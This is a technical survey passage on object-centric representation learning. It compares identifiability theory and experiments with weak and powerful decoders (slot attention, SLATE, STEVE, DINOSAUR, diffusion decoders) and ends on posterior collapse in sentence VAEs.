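*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem using a stricter condition. It calls a generator compositional if every pixel in a given scene responds to at most one slot. That slot can differ from scene to scene, as it must when objects move. Lachapelle and colleagues showed that smooth decoders with this property are always additive, but that some additive decoders lack it.

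A generator can be compositional even if one of its slots describes two objects, so Brady and colleagues add a second condition, irreducibility. They define it using the Jacobian, the table of how much each pixel changes when each factor changes slightly. The rank of this table is the number of independent ways the pixels can change. A slot is irreducible if, for every split of its pixels into two groups, the ranks of the two groups add up to more than the rank for all its pixels together.

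A disc with soft edges is irreducible when its slot holds its two coordinates. As the disc moves, its left half can change in two independent ways, so that half has rank two. The right half also has rank two, but so does the whole disc, because the halves share information. If one slot held two discs that move separately, the whole would have rank four, exactly the sum of the two discs' ranks, and the condition for irreducibility would fail.

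Brady and colleagues relate this definition of an object, which is stated in terms of pixels and factors, to principles from the psychology of perception. If position is the shared information, the definition resembles the Gestalt law of common fate, by which people group things that move together. The definition does not depend on how often things appear together, so a coffee cup and a table are separate objects even though the cup makes a table more likely to be in the picture. Unlike the reconstruction loss alone, the theory gives a reason to expect that the recovered units will be meaningful to people.

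To measure how far a decoder is from compositional, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

$$C(\hat f,\hat z)=\sum_{n}\sum_{k<j}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\hat f_n}{\partial\hat z_k}\right\rVert\left\lVert\frac{\partial\hat f_n}{\partial\hat z_j}\right\rVert .$$

For each pixel $n$ and each pair of slots, the contrast multiplies the pixel's sensitivities to the two slots. It is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. If the generator is compositional and irreducible, a model of the right size that brings both the reconstruction error and the contrast to zero represents one object in each slot.

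The proof works by counting. Suppose the scene has $K$ objects with $M$ factors each and the code has $K$ slots of $M$ numbers. A slot that draws one whole object and part of another would need more than $M$ numbers. Splitting the objects among the slots would also take too many numbers, because the parts of an irreducible object share information, and the code has only enough numbers to store each object once. The model could still let some pixels depend on two slots, but then the contrast would not be zero.

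Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots, varying the weight on the contrast. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots, and those that failed to reach low contrast did worse, whether the factors were dependent or independent. On images, computing the contrast's gradient takes a lot of compute, so they measured the contrast in existing kinds of model (MONet, slot attention and an additive autoencoder) without training on it. Models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error again tended to recover the slots better.

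### Does the theory rule out a whole scene in one slot?

Both theorems exclude the collapse that GENESIS shows with an expressive decoder and a large code, but only because they fix the size of the slots. They seem to contradict that collapse because they do not restrict the network for each slot.

In the two-ball example, each ball has two coordinates. If each of the model's two slots holds four numbers instead of two, the encoder can put all four coordinates into the first slot, whose network then draws both balls. The second slot stays constant and contributes a black picture. This decoder is still a sum of one function per slot. The contrast is exactly zero because no pixel depends on both slots, and the reconstruction is perfect. The model therefore minimizes the training objective with the whole scene in one slot.

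With slots of two numbers, it could not do so, because no smooth, invertible map can turn four independent coordinates into two numbers. The assumption about size therefore acts as a bottleneck on each slot, and the theorems combine this bottleneck with a restriction on the decoder's form. Consistent with this, GENESIS's larger decoder did divide scenes when the code was small.

Brady and colleagues point out that their theorem fails in its current form if the learned code is larger than the true one, and they cite the GENESIS experiments on this point. They also note that the most successful models often use larger codes. In their own image experiments, for example, the scenes contained two to four objects with five factors each, or at most 20 numbers, while the models had four slots of 16 numbers, or 64.

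Slots of that size leave room for the collapse, so something else must favor separate slots. The slow learning of a broadcast decoder is one candidate, so a decoder's weakness can still matter even if its form is right. The case for form over weakness is convincing if the designer knows how many numbers an object needs, but in practice the designer usually has to guess.

Oversized slots in these experiments also carried some information about objects other than their own. Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder ignores this extra information, which would explain why the masks still look clean.

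### Occlusion, reflections and identical objects

Real images also break the assumptions when objects overlap. Suppose an image has two white balls on a black background, and each may or may not cover a particular pixel. The pixel is 0 if neither ball covers it and 1 if either or both do. For an additive decoder, the values for "neither" and "both" must have the same sum as the values for "only the first" and "only the second", but here the sums are 1 and 2. An additive decoder therefore can't represent overlapping objects, however powerful its networks are. The linear decoder in the two-bit example failed because it had to satisfy the same equality.

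Mixture decoders can handle overlap, but they are not additive, because normalising the masks makes each one depend on all the slots. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge this and present additive decoders as an approximation that may still be informative.

Identical objects cause another difficulty. If two balls look the same, exchanging their slot contents leaves the picture unchanged, so no encoder can tell from the picture which code produced it. When one network draws every slot, as is usual, such an exchange never changes the picture. The theorems, however, assume a generator with exactly one code per image and a fixed number of objects.

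Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the ban on interaction. Their starting point is that different objects do affect one another, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, but more simply than the parts of a single object do. They grade interactions by order:

- With no interaction, no pixel responds to both slots. This is compositionality.
- With first-order interaction, a pixel may respond to both slots, but its response to one does not depend on the other. This is additivity.
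- With second-order interaction, one slot may change a pixel's response to another, but only at a constant rate.

If a pixel's brightness is the strength of a lamp multiplied by the reflectance of a surface, the lamp and the surface have a second-order interaction. In general, a generator whose slots interact up to order $n$ has the form

$$f(z)=\sum_k f^{(k)}(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n}c_\alpha z^\alpha .$$

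The first sum is the additive decoder. The second contains products of at most $n$ factors, which may come from different slots, and weights each product by a fixed picture $c_\alpha$. The functions $f^{(k)}$ can again be as complicated as one likes.

Interaction asymmetry is the assumption that different slots interact at order $n$ at most, while any division of a single slot leaves two parts that interact at order $n+1$. If a model spreads one true slot over two learned slots, the two parts interact at order $n+1$, which a decoder limited to order $n$ between slots can't reproduce. Further conditions ensure that the model can't remove the interaction by re-expressing the factors. Brady and colleagues proved the result for $n=0$, $1$ and $2$, and conjectured that it holds for higher orders. The first two cases recover versions of both 2023 theorems.

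Even the second-order form is restrictive. A pixel on a cube darkens abruptly when the edge of a ball's shadow reaches it, and where the edge falls depends on the positions of both objects. A sum of products of two factors can't in general produce such an edge.

In their experiments, Brady and colleagues used a flexible transformer as the decoder and encouraged this form by adding two penalties to the loss, rather than building it in. The interaction penalty rises when a pixel attends to more than one slot. The capacity penalty, which is the one used in VAEs, discourages the code from using more numbers than it needs, since the code's true size is usually unknown. They tested the model on Sprites, which has flat shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, where objects cast shadows and reflections.

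The table gives their scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. The object score is an adjusted Rand index, computed after assigning each pixel to the slot with the most influence on it. The single-slot score measures how far one slot alone determines each pixel.

| Encoder, decoder and penalties | Sprites: object | Sprites: single-slot | CLEVR6: object | CLEVR6: single-slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
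| Slot attention, broadcast decoder | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformers, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, interaction penalty | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformers, capacity penalty | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The capacity penalty produced most of the improvement, although the theory emphasizes interaction. On CLEVR6, the interaction penalty alone lowered the mean object score, and the results varied widely between runs. Brady and colleagues observed that the capacity penalty sometimes also reduced interaction, so the effects of capacity and interaction are hard to separate.

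Neither penalty prevents the collapse in the example with two balls. The capacity penalty adds up a term for every number in the code, regardless of which slot the number belongs to, and the interaction penalty is zero if every pixel attends to the same single slot. The good scores must therefore depend partly on other parts of the design, perhaps the size of each slot or the order in which the transformer learns.

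The broadcast decoder had the best scores on CLEVR6 but failed to draw the reflections between objects. The transformer with both penalties drew them but had a lower single-slot score. A reflection should lower that score, since two objects determine each pixel in it.

### A restriction on the slots instead

Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* and restricted the distribution of the codes. In their version of slot attention, each slot is a Gaussian distribution with a mean, a spread and a weight. The module repeatedly computes the probability that each image feature belongs to each slot, then uses those probabilities and the features to update each slot's mean, spread and weight. This closely follows expectation-maximisation, the standard procedure for fitting a mixture of Gaussians.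 Pooling the slots over all images gives a large mixture that serves as the slots' prior distribution.

The decoder may now combine slots non-additively, but it must be piecewise affine, as many common networks are. This means that each of its pieces is a linear map plus a shift. It must also be "weakly injective", which means roughly that each image in some region has exactly one code and almost no image has infinitely many. Under these conditions, two models that fit the same data have the same slots up to reordering and an affine map.

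The proof adapts a result by Kivva and colleagues. Around a suitable image, both decoders are affine and invertible, so within a small region one model's mixture is an affine copy of the other's. Two Gaussian mixtures that are equal in a small region are equal everywhere, so the affine relation holds for the whole code.

This guarantee concerns agreement between models. Kori and colleagues do not assume irreducibility, so their theorem does not require a slot to match an object. Two models could agree on slots that each cover half an object. The affine map can also mix colour with position within a slot.

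Their experiments compare decoders as well as priors. On CLEVR, ordinary slot attention reached a foreground ARI of 0.96 with a broadcast-style decoder but only 0.62 with a standard convolutional one that did not draw the slots separately. With probabilistic slot attention, the score fell only from 0.95 to 0.84. On Objects Room, the ordinary version fell from 0.79 to 0.41 and the probabilistic one from 0.81 to 0.78. The mixture prior thus prevented much of the loss in segmentation accuracy caused by changing the decoder's form.

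It helped less with the quantity that the theorem is about. To measure this, Kori and colleagues trained models from different random starts, matched their slots, fitted an affine map and calculated the correlation. On Objects Room, probabilistic slot attention scored 0.71 with the broadcast-style decoder and 0.44 with the convolutional one, slightly below the 0.48 of ordinary slot attention with the same convolutional decoder. On CLEVR, these three combinations scored 0.66, 0.56 and 0.23, and probabilistic slot attention with a transformer decoder scored 0.73. They conclude that it may be best to restrict both the slots and the decoder.

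The weights also help when the number of objects is unknown, because the weight of an unused slot falls towards zero and the model can drop that slot. The resulting estimate of the number of slots was off by an average of 1.03 on CLEVR and 0.58 on Objects Room.

### Why restrict the decoder and not the encoder?

If form is what matters, one might impose it on the encoder and drop the decoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) examined this option in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* for generators of the form in *Interaction Asymmetry*. Their test is whether a model still recovers the right slots for combinations absent from its training data, such as a penguin in a desert when all the penguins in training stood in snow.

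A designer can write the required form directly into a decoder, for instance as one network per slot plus some learned products. The encoder has to invert this generator, and the inverse has no comparably simple form. Brady and colleagues proved that if an image has at least as many values as the cube of the number of factors, the encoder's first and second derivatives at a given image can take almost any values. A 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 values, which is enough for 23 factors. Some structure remains, but only along the directions in which real images vary. Nobody knows these directions for combinations that never appeared in training, so a designer can't enforce the structure for them.

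In experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained without a decoder often failed on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models with a suitably restricted decoder improved without additional data. An ordinary autoencoder does not get this benefit automatically, because its encoder has seen only the training combinations and can output the wrong code for a new one. Brady and colleagues therefore searched for a code from which the decoder reproduces the new image, or trained the encoder further on images that the decoder generated.

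## The case for a powerful decoder

The experiments that supported weak decoders mostly used images of coloured solids, flat shapes and piles of blocks. Objects in photographs have patterns and shadows, and their colours often match the background. Singh and colleagues argued that a weak decoder's bias towards simple pictures is a disadvantage in such scenes. They call the choice between blurred details and poorly separated objects the "slot-decoding dilemma", and built SLATE to avoid it.

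### Colour bias

Singh and colleagues argue that on harder images the weak decoder also divides the scene in the wrong places, which matters more than blur to a designer who wants readable slots. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates, so a broadcast decoder tends to give them nearly the same colour. This helps to separate a white ball from a grey one, but only because each ball is a single colour.

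When colours do not match objects, the same tendency causes two kinds of error, which Singh and colleagues call colour bias. An object with several colours may be split across slots, because two slots that each output one colour can reproduce a red and white shirt sooner than one slot that has to change colour at the seam. Separate objects of similar colour may share a slot, because one colour function works for both.

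Photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset show the second error. Slot attention with a mixture decoder usually put the hair and the background in one slot when both were dark, but could separate them when their colours clearly differed, which is a good reason to think colour caused the error. SLATE separated them in both cases. On handwritten digits with textures added, the mixture model combined parts of the digit with parts of the background. For both datasets, the evidence is example pictures, without segmentation scores.

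### How a transformer might escape the dilemma

SLATE's decoder predicts one symbol for each patch of 4 by 4 pixels, rather than computing colours from coordinates. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a sequence of 1,024 symbols from a vocabulary of 4,096. A striped patch has its own symbol, just as a plain patch does. The transformer still has to predict which symbol comes next, but it has no built-in bias towards large areas of even colour.

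A mixture decoder also draws each slot separately, a limitation that Singh and colleagues call pixel independence. This causes visible errors when someone combines slots from different pictures. In 3D Shapes, a dataset with one solid in a coloured room, the floor slot also draws the solid's shadow. If someone swaps in a different solid, the shadow keeps its old size. SLATE can fit the shadow to the new solid because its transformer uses all the slots at once.

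This explains why SLATE can produce better images, but not why its slots should hold separate objects, since such a powerful decoder could presumably use a scrambled code too. Singh and colleagues proposed that the slots need to encode only what the objects are and where they are, and that the transformer can model reflections and occlusion itself. They hoped for this division, but the proposal gives no reason why training should produce it. In a later paper, Singh and colleagues point to the encoder instead, where slots compete for parts of the image. This competition acts as a bottleneck that encourages each slot to cover a meaningful region. If so, the pressure towards objects comes from slot attention, and the decoder only has to avoid counteracting it.

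### SLATE's scores

Singh and colleagues compared SLATE with slot attention and a mixture decoder on seven datasets. They measured reconstruction with squared error, which compares each reconstruction with its original, and with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, using the statistics of features from a pretrained image classifier. Lower is better for both measures.

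| Dataset | Squared error: mixture | Squared error: SLATE | FID: mixture | FID: SLATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 47.9 | 71.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| CLEVR with a mirror | 29.6 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 37.4 |
| ShapeStacks | 233.7 | 111.9 | 139.7 | 30.2 |
| Bitmoji | 388.7 | 261.1 | 67.7 | 11.9 |
| Textured MNIST | 295.2 | 149.0 | 180.0 | 55.0 |
| CelebA | 722.6 | 1,047.7 | 161.3 | 34.2 |
| CLEVRTex | 526.2 | 498.4 | 193.0 | 58.9 |

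SLATE had a better FID than the mixture model on all seven datasets, though only slightly on 3D Shapes. Its squared error was worse on three, including a version of CLEVR to which Singh and colleagues had added a mirror. They point out that the mixture model trains directly on squared error and SLATE does not, which is a fair reason not to make much of the gap. But FID does not measure whether each reconstruction matches its original. A decoder that draws a sharp, realistic face with the wrong hair can have a good FID and a poor squared error. SLATE's better FID therefore doesn't show that its slots contain more information about the picture.

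Recombining slots is a better test of whether each one holds a reusable unit. Singh and colleagues grouped the slots from the training pictures into clusters, which corresponded to things like hair, faces, floors and walls. They then picked one slot at random from each cluster and decoded the combination. SLATE again had the better FID on all seven datasets. People preferred its pictures to the mixture model's in 95% of comparisons on Bitmoji and 99% on CLEVRTex, which has textured solids, but had no real preference on 3D Shapes (50.4%). SLATE could also draw two towers of blocks after training only on pictures with one, with an FID of 82.4 against the mixture model's 172.8.

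These results fit the idea that a powerful decoder matters most when scenes are complicated. But the scores measure image quality, and a powerful decoder may be able to produce a plausible image even from a badly divided slot. To evaluate the slots themselves, Singh and colleagues relied on example attention maps, which they judged generally comparable to the mixture model's and clearly better on textured images.

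### STEVE and textured video

In 2022, Singh and colleagues reported segmentation scores for STEVE, a version of SLATE for video. STEVE starts each new frame with the slots from the previous one, updates them by attending to the new frame's features, and reconstructs the frame with a SLATE decoder. The most useful comparison is with SAVi, a video model with a similar encoder but a mixture decoder.

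On five synthetic datasets with textured scenes, STEVE had a clearly higher foreground ARI than the mixture models SAVi and OP3. On the sixth, CATER, which has no complex textures, it did about as well as OP3 and slightly worse than SAVi. When the mixture models failed on the textured videos, they usually divided every frame into the same fixed regions. On real footage, STEVE scored about twice as high as the baselines for traffic and about three times as high for fish in an aquarium.

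Singh and colleagues tested whether a stronger mixture decoder would be enough by giving SAVi a more flexible convolutional decoder. SAVi's scores on the textured datasets stayed the same or rose slightly, and it still cut the frames into fixed regions. (In the SLATE paper, a similar swap had made slots take in several objects.) Singh and colleagues concluded that the autoregressive transformer's expressiveness was what mattered. But the transformer also combines the slots differently, receives the preceding symbols and trains on symbols instead of colours. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of expressiveness.

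They also froze STEVE's slots and trained a new mixture decoder, identical to SAVi's, to reconstruct the video from those slots. This decoder's masks were better than the baselines' on all the textured datasets. So a weak decoder could find the objects in slots that a powerful decoder had helped to train, although training with the weak decoder from the start had not produced such slots. A code can suit a weak decoder and still be hard to reach by training with one. The argument for weak decoders concerns which codes allow a low loss, and does little to establish whether training will find them.

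STEVE's success came from training on video as well as from its decoder. SLATE, trained on single frames from the same videos, scored lower than STEVE on every dataset. The gap was especially large on MOVi-Tex, where the objects and the background have the same material. STEVE still scored higher when Singh and colleagues tested it on a single frame, so motion in the training videos had improved how it divided still images.

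### Changing what the decoder reconstructs

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* casts doubt on the progress made by SLATE and STEVE. On MOVi-C and MOVi-E, which contain synthetic scenes of realistic scanned objects, slot attention, SLATE and STEVE all did only about as well as the baseline of regular blocks. On MOVi-C, STEVE had a foreground ARI of 44.3, compared with 43.8 for the blocks. On MOVi-E, all three models scored slightly below the blocks' 45.4. Singh and colleagues had reported 52.2 for STEVE on MOVi-E, but the testing procedures differed. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, SLATE began to form meaningful regions, but the researchers had to stop training early because longer training reduced its performance to the level of slot attention.

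They suspected that the reconstruction target was the main problem. Their model, DINOSAUR, first passes the image through a frozen vision transformer, which was trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO and outputs a grid of feature vectors. DINOSAUR's decoder has to reconstruct these vectors instead of the pixels. The features vary much less within an object than its colours do, so the two halves of a red and white shirt should have similar features. A decoder biased towards smooth functions is then more likely to represent the shirt as one object.

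DINOSAUR, using a small network as a broadcast decoder, reached a foreground ARI of 68.6 on MOVi-C and 65.1 on MOVi-E. Two further experiments suggest that these results came from reconstructing pretrained features instead of pixels. Slot attention divided the images into stripes when it used the pretrained network as its encoder but still reconstructed pixels. An encoder trained from scratch to reconstruct the features did about as well overall as the pretrained one.

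Colour bias therefore depends on the target as well as the decoder. A weak decoder can find objects in complicated scenes if the target is simple within each object. This counters the claim that weak decoders work only on simple scenes, but it requires a pretrained network whose features already group much of the image usefully.

### DINOSAUR with two decoders

The researchers also trained DINOSAUR with an autoregressive transformer decoder, so the two decoders can be compared on the same target. The weaker one is the broadcast decoder, which uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The table combines their results for MOVi-C and two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Object overlap is the mean best overlap (mBO) with the mask of each individual object. Class overlap is the same score for masks that merge all objects of a class, such as all the sheep in a field.

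| Dataset | Decoder | Foreground ARI | Object overlap | Class overlap | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | MLP | 66.0 | 35.0 | – | 0.24 |
| MOVi-C | Transformer | 55.7 | 42.4 | – | 0.14 |
| PASCAL VOC | MLP | 24.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 0.33 |
| PASCAL VOC | Transformer | 24.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 0.17 |
| COCO | MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| COCO | Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 0.16 |

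The transformer reconstructed the features much more accurately than the MLP and had better overlap on every dataset. But the MLP grouped pixels into objects better on MOVi-C and COCO, and about equally well on PASCAL VOC.

The pictures help to explain the scores. On MOVi-C, the transformer drew tighter outlines but used spare slots to split objects. On photographs, it tended to put related objects into one slot, whereas the MLP was more likely to keep them apart. This grouping accounts for the transformer's large advantage in class overlap. People understand both the class of sheep and an individual sheep, so neither decoder is simply more interpretable. *Bridging the Gap* suggests that the transformer groups by class because it has access to the whole image and is more expressive, but offers no experiment that separates these two causes.

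Another experiment varied the size of both decoders on COCO. The MLP had four layers with a width of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 units, and the transformer had two, three or four layers. The researchers tried each with slots of 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. Widening the MLP slightly improved its foreground ARI, which should have fallen if weaker decoders were always better. Adding layers to the transformer made little difference. The MLP generally still scored higher on grouping and the transformer on overlap, so over this range the type of decoder mattered more than its size. This is consistent with the identifiability theorems' emphasis on form, though the theorems don't cover these models.

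### When the transformer collapses

The size of the slots mattered much more for the transformer. With slots of 64 or 128 numbers, training could collapse, leaving one or two slots to represent the whole image. In the GENESIS experiments, the collapse happened with large codes, so making the code smaller does not reliably prevent it. With 512 numbers, training became unstable for both decoders, possibly because of limited numerical precision.

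The transformer decoder also collapsed when *Bridging the Gap* used a larger vision transformer with finer patches, which gave 784 feature vectors of 768 numbers each. On COCO, foreground ARI was 13.1, compared with 34.1 for the same kind of network on a coarser grid of 196 vectors. The paper attributes the collapse to the decoder's high capacity, which lets it reconstruct the features from only a few slots.

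The results of two changes support this explanation. Shrinking the target grid from 784 vectors to 196 raised the score to 35.8. An intermediate grid of 441 vectors gave 20.1, with large differences between runs. Keeping 784 vectors but using a network with only 384 numbers per vector gave 34.3. The loss curves showed no sign of unstable training, and the MLP worked with the large network on MOVi-C and MOVi-E.

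However, both remedies change the target as well as the decoder's capacity. Neighbouring vectors on a fine grid cover smaller areas and are probably more alike, so the preceding vectors may make the next one easier to predict. The transformer might then make little use of the slots because the preceding vectors are more informative, even if its extra capacity has little effect.

The researchers recommend trying the MLP first on a new dataset. On KITTI, a set of city driving videos, the transformer found no object groupings, and they used the MLP with slots of only 32 numbers.

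### How a linear decoder fails

DINOSAUR's MLP is weak compared with a transformer, but it still has four layers. Suppose a designer weakens it further and makes it linear. The decoder adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the slot $s_k$, then computes the raw mask value and the features by linear maps:

$$\alpha_{k,i}=w\cdot(s_k+p_i)+c,\qquad \hat y_{k,i}=W(s_k+p_i)+b.$$

A softmax over the slots depends only on the differences between their raw values. For slots $k$ and $l$ the difference is

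$$\alpha_{k,i}-\alpha_{l,i}=w\cdot(s_k-s_l),$$

and the position has dropped out. If a slot has 70% of the weight in the top left corner, it has 70% everywhere, so no slot can mark out a region. Write $m_k$ for this constant weight. Since the weights add up to one, the full reconstruction is

$$\hat y_i=W\sum_k m_k s_k+Wp_i+b.$$

The first term is the same at every position, and the rest is the same for every image, so the decoder can only add a uniform shift to one fixed pattern. It can't show a cat on the left of one picture and on the right of another, whatever the encoder puts in the slots. The same limit applies if the decoder receives the coordinates as extra inputs instead of adding a position vector.

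To draw an object in a particular place, the decoder has to let the slot change the effect of the position, which requires a nonlinear function. Adding a hidden layer makes such functions possible. Without one, the decoder fails for the opposite reason to the transformer. Its only information about the image comes from the slots, but it can't use them to determine where anything is.

### Changing the order of the patches

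An autoregressive decoder can also rely on the preceding patches instead of the slots, so that the slots fail to capture the objects. SPOT (Kakogeorgiou et al., 2024) addresses this problem by changing the order in which the decoder predicts the patches. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau et al., 2026) describes this change as a way to make decoding depend more on the slots.

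The decoder usually predicts a 14 by 14 grid of patches from left to right and top to bottom, so the first patch has no predecessors and the last has 195. A patch in the middle of a dog always comes after the patches above it, which may already show the dog's back, so the decoder often has enough context to predict the dog without the slots. The patches with the least context are always at the top of the picture, where there may be only sky.

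If the order varies, the dog's patches sometimes come first. The decoder then has little context from earlier patches, so training rewards an encoder that puts information about the dog into a slot. Later patches still have many predecessors to provide context, but varying the order makes the decoder need slots for every part of the image.

SPOT keeps the transformer decoder's layers and width unchanged but removes some of the context it could otherwise rely on. This approach is therefore compatible with the argument for weak decoders, if "weak" includes limits on context.

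### Diffusion decoders

More recent models often use diffusion decoders, which remove noise step by step. In the COCO results listed in *CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025), SlotDiffusion reached a foreground ARI of 37.3 and an object overlap of 31.4, and Stable-LSD, another diffusion model, reached 35.0 and 30.4. Both scored between DINOSAUR's MLP and transformer decoders on foreground ARI, and close to the transformer decoder on overlap.

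CTRL-O, which has an MLP decoder, lets a user describe an object in words to choose what a slot represents. On COCO, the model also receives the position of each object's centre. With this extra supervision, its foreground ARI rose to 47.5, but its object overlap was only 27.2. Didolkar and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the MLP, because transformer and diffusion decoders produce sharper masks. The scores fit that explanation, though the models differ in more than their decoders. Training also matters, since a version trained directly on the true masks reached an overlap of 35.4.

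Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *Slot-RAE*, trained a diffusion decoder on the kind of features that DINOSAUR reconstructs. They mix the true feature map $F_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$F_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,F_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and train a 12-layer transformer to predict the noise from $F_t$ and the slots. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains. When it is close to one, $F_t$ already contains nearly everything the slots could add. When it is close to zero, the slots are almost the only source of information about the image.

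Chapin and colleagues compared decoders on features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, two successors of DINO. The table gives object overlap, averaged over three runs.

| Decoder | COCO, DINOv2 | COCO, DINOv3 | PASCAL VOC, DINOv2 | PASCAL VOC, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 38.1 |
| Autoregressive transformer | 33.3 | 29.3 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| Diffusion transformer | 29.1 | 32.3 | 45.0 | 50.1 |

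Moving to DINOv3 improved the diffusion decoder's results on both PASCAL VOC and COCO and worsened the MLP's. The autoregressive transformer improved on PASCAL VOC but got worse on COCO. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the newer features are too complex for simple decoders to reconstruct from a few slots, while a diffusion decoder can model their distribution. If so, the right strength for a decoder depends on the features it reconstructs, and those from a better pretrained network may require a stronger decoder.

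The evidence for this is limited. The autoregressive transformer with DINOv2 still has the best object overlap on COCO in this comparison. The comparison also reports measures of overlap but not foreground ARI, the score on which DINOSAUR's MLP did well. Differences of a few points between papers are also hard to interpret, because Stable-LSD's object overlap on COCO is 30.4 in the CTRL-O comparison and 25.9 in this one.

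Diffusion decoders can also ignore their slots. According to Chapin and colleagues, earlier diffusion models depend on classifier-free guidance when they generate images, which runs the decoder once with the slots and once without them, then amplifies the difference. Without this guidance, the models rely on what they learned about images in general. Slot-RAE works without it, and images made by swapping its slots between photographs had a slightly better FID (50.0) than those from two earlier models (53.6 and 56.0).

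### What slots can leave out

Sabri and colleagues argue that the context available to a powerful decoder can improve the slots, though most researchers treat it as a risk to them. An MLP decoder receives only the slots, so each slot has to store where its object is as well as what it is. A transformer decoder that also receives image features can get the position from them, so the slot can be used to describe the object itself.

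They tested this by computing slots from one image and decoding them against a shifted copy. Two decoders without access to the image drew the object in its old place, while the transformer's attention followed it to the new one. They trained their model, SemanticSlots, on still images with the same type of transformer decoder as DINOSAUR. It can segment a whole video with the slots from the first frame, although updating them at every frame works better. With updates, it reached an ARI of 86.6 with the background included and an mBO of 62.8 on YouTube-VIS, a set of natural videos. These scores were 39.8 and 21.3 points above the best earlier results, but the model differs from its predecessors in its training as well as its decoder.

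Sabri and colleagues call such slots "position-invariant", but the shifted image shows only that the decoder can use a slot after its object has moved. The slot may still contain information about position, and an earlier test in *Bridging the Gap* suggests that it contains some. *Bridging the Gap* trained small networks to predict the class and coordinates of objects in COCO from DINOSAUR's slots. The coordinates were only a little harder to predict from slots trained with the transformer than from those trained with the MLP. The paper suggests that even this small difference might arise because the transformer often puts several separate objects in one slot, which makes the centre of any one of them harder to find.

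## Does a weak decoder make the code informative or interpretable?

A strong decoder can fail by bypassing the code and predicting each word from the words before it, or by making full use of an entangled code that it has the capacity to untangle. Giving the decoder the code of a different input would distinguish these failures. The loss would hardly change if the decoder bypasses the code, whereas a decoder that relies on an entangled code would reconstruct the wrong input. In the two-bit example, the network that untangles the XOR code certainly uses it.

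A code that the decoder bypasses may contain almost nothing, while an entangled code contains the information in an awkward form. Weakening the decoder could fix one of these problems without fixing the other. Behjati's objection to powerful decoders concerns codes that the decoder does use. She supports it by citing *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015), but that paper's main finding about decoders is that its decoder bypassed the code.

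### Posterior collapse

Bowman and colleagues wanted a single vector to hold the global properties of a sentence, such as its topic and style. They built a VAE from two single-layer LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word. For a sentence $x$ the encoder outputs a distribution of noisy codes $q(z\mid x)$, the posterior, and training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

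The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior, a fixed Gaussian distribution $p(z)$. It is zero only if the two are equal, and if they are equal for every sentence, the code carries no information about the input.

Most training runs ended in this state, which researchers now call posterior collapse. During training the decoder also receives the true preceding words, and it can predict the next word well from those. Early on, noise in the code disturbs the LSTM, so it learns to ignore the code. The encoder then receives almost no training signal, and the model stays collapsed. Earlier VAEs for images avoided this because their decoders predicted each pixel independently, using only the code.

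If the decoder is good enough, using the code does not lower the total loss. Let $H$ be the entropy of the sentences, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach without a code, and let $I$ be the average information that the code carries about the sentence. With the code, the reconstruction loss can fall to $H-I$ at best, but the KL term averages at least $I$, so their sum never falls below $H$. A decoder that already reaches $H$ from the preceding words therefore cannot improve on it by using the code. A weaker decoder starts above $H$, so the code can reduce its reconstruction loss by more than the KL term adds.

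Bowman and colleagues' results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, fit this account. They compared VAEs with language models that have the same kind of decoder but no code. The figures are negative log-likelihoods on the test set, so lower is better.

| What the decoder sees | No code | VAE: reconstruction | VAE: KL cost | VAE: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preceding words | 100 | 99 | 2 | 101 |
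| No preceding words | 135 | 110 | 15 | 125 |

The code lowers the ordinary decoder's loss on the text by 1 but adds 2 for encoding, while for the decoder without context it lowers that loss by 25 and adds 15. Even with its informative code, the weakened model has a higher total loss than an ordinary language model with no code, so someone choosing by total loss would pick the ordinary model. The VAE totals are upper bounds, so they may slightly overstate the loss.

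The ordinary VAE in the table used its code only because Bowman and colleagues had taken two precautions. They set the weight on the KL term to zero at first and raised it gradually, so that the encoder could begin by storing information without penalty. They also weakened the decoder by replacing some of the true preceding words with a placeholder, which they called word dropout. Without both precautions, the KL term reliably went to zero. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) also warns that the gradual weighting usually fails without word dropout or early stopping.

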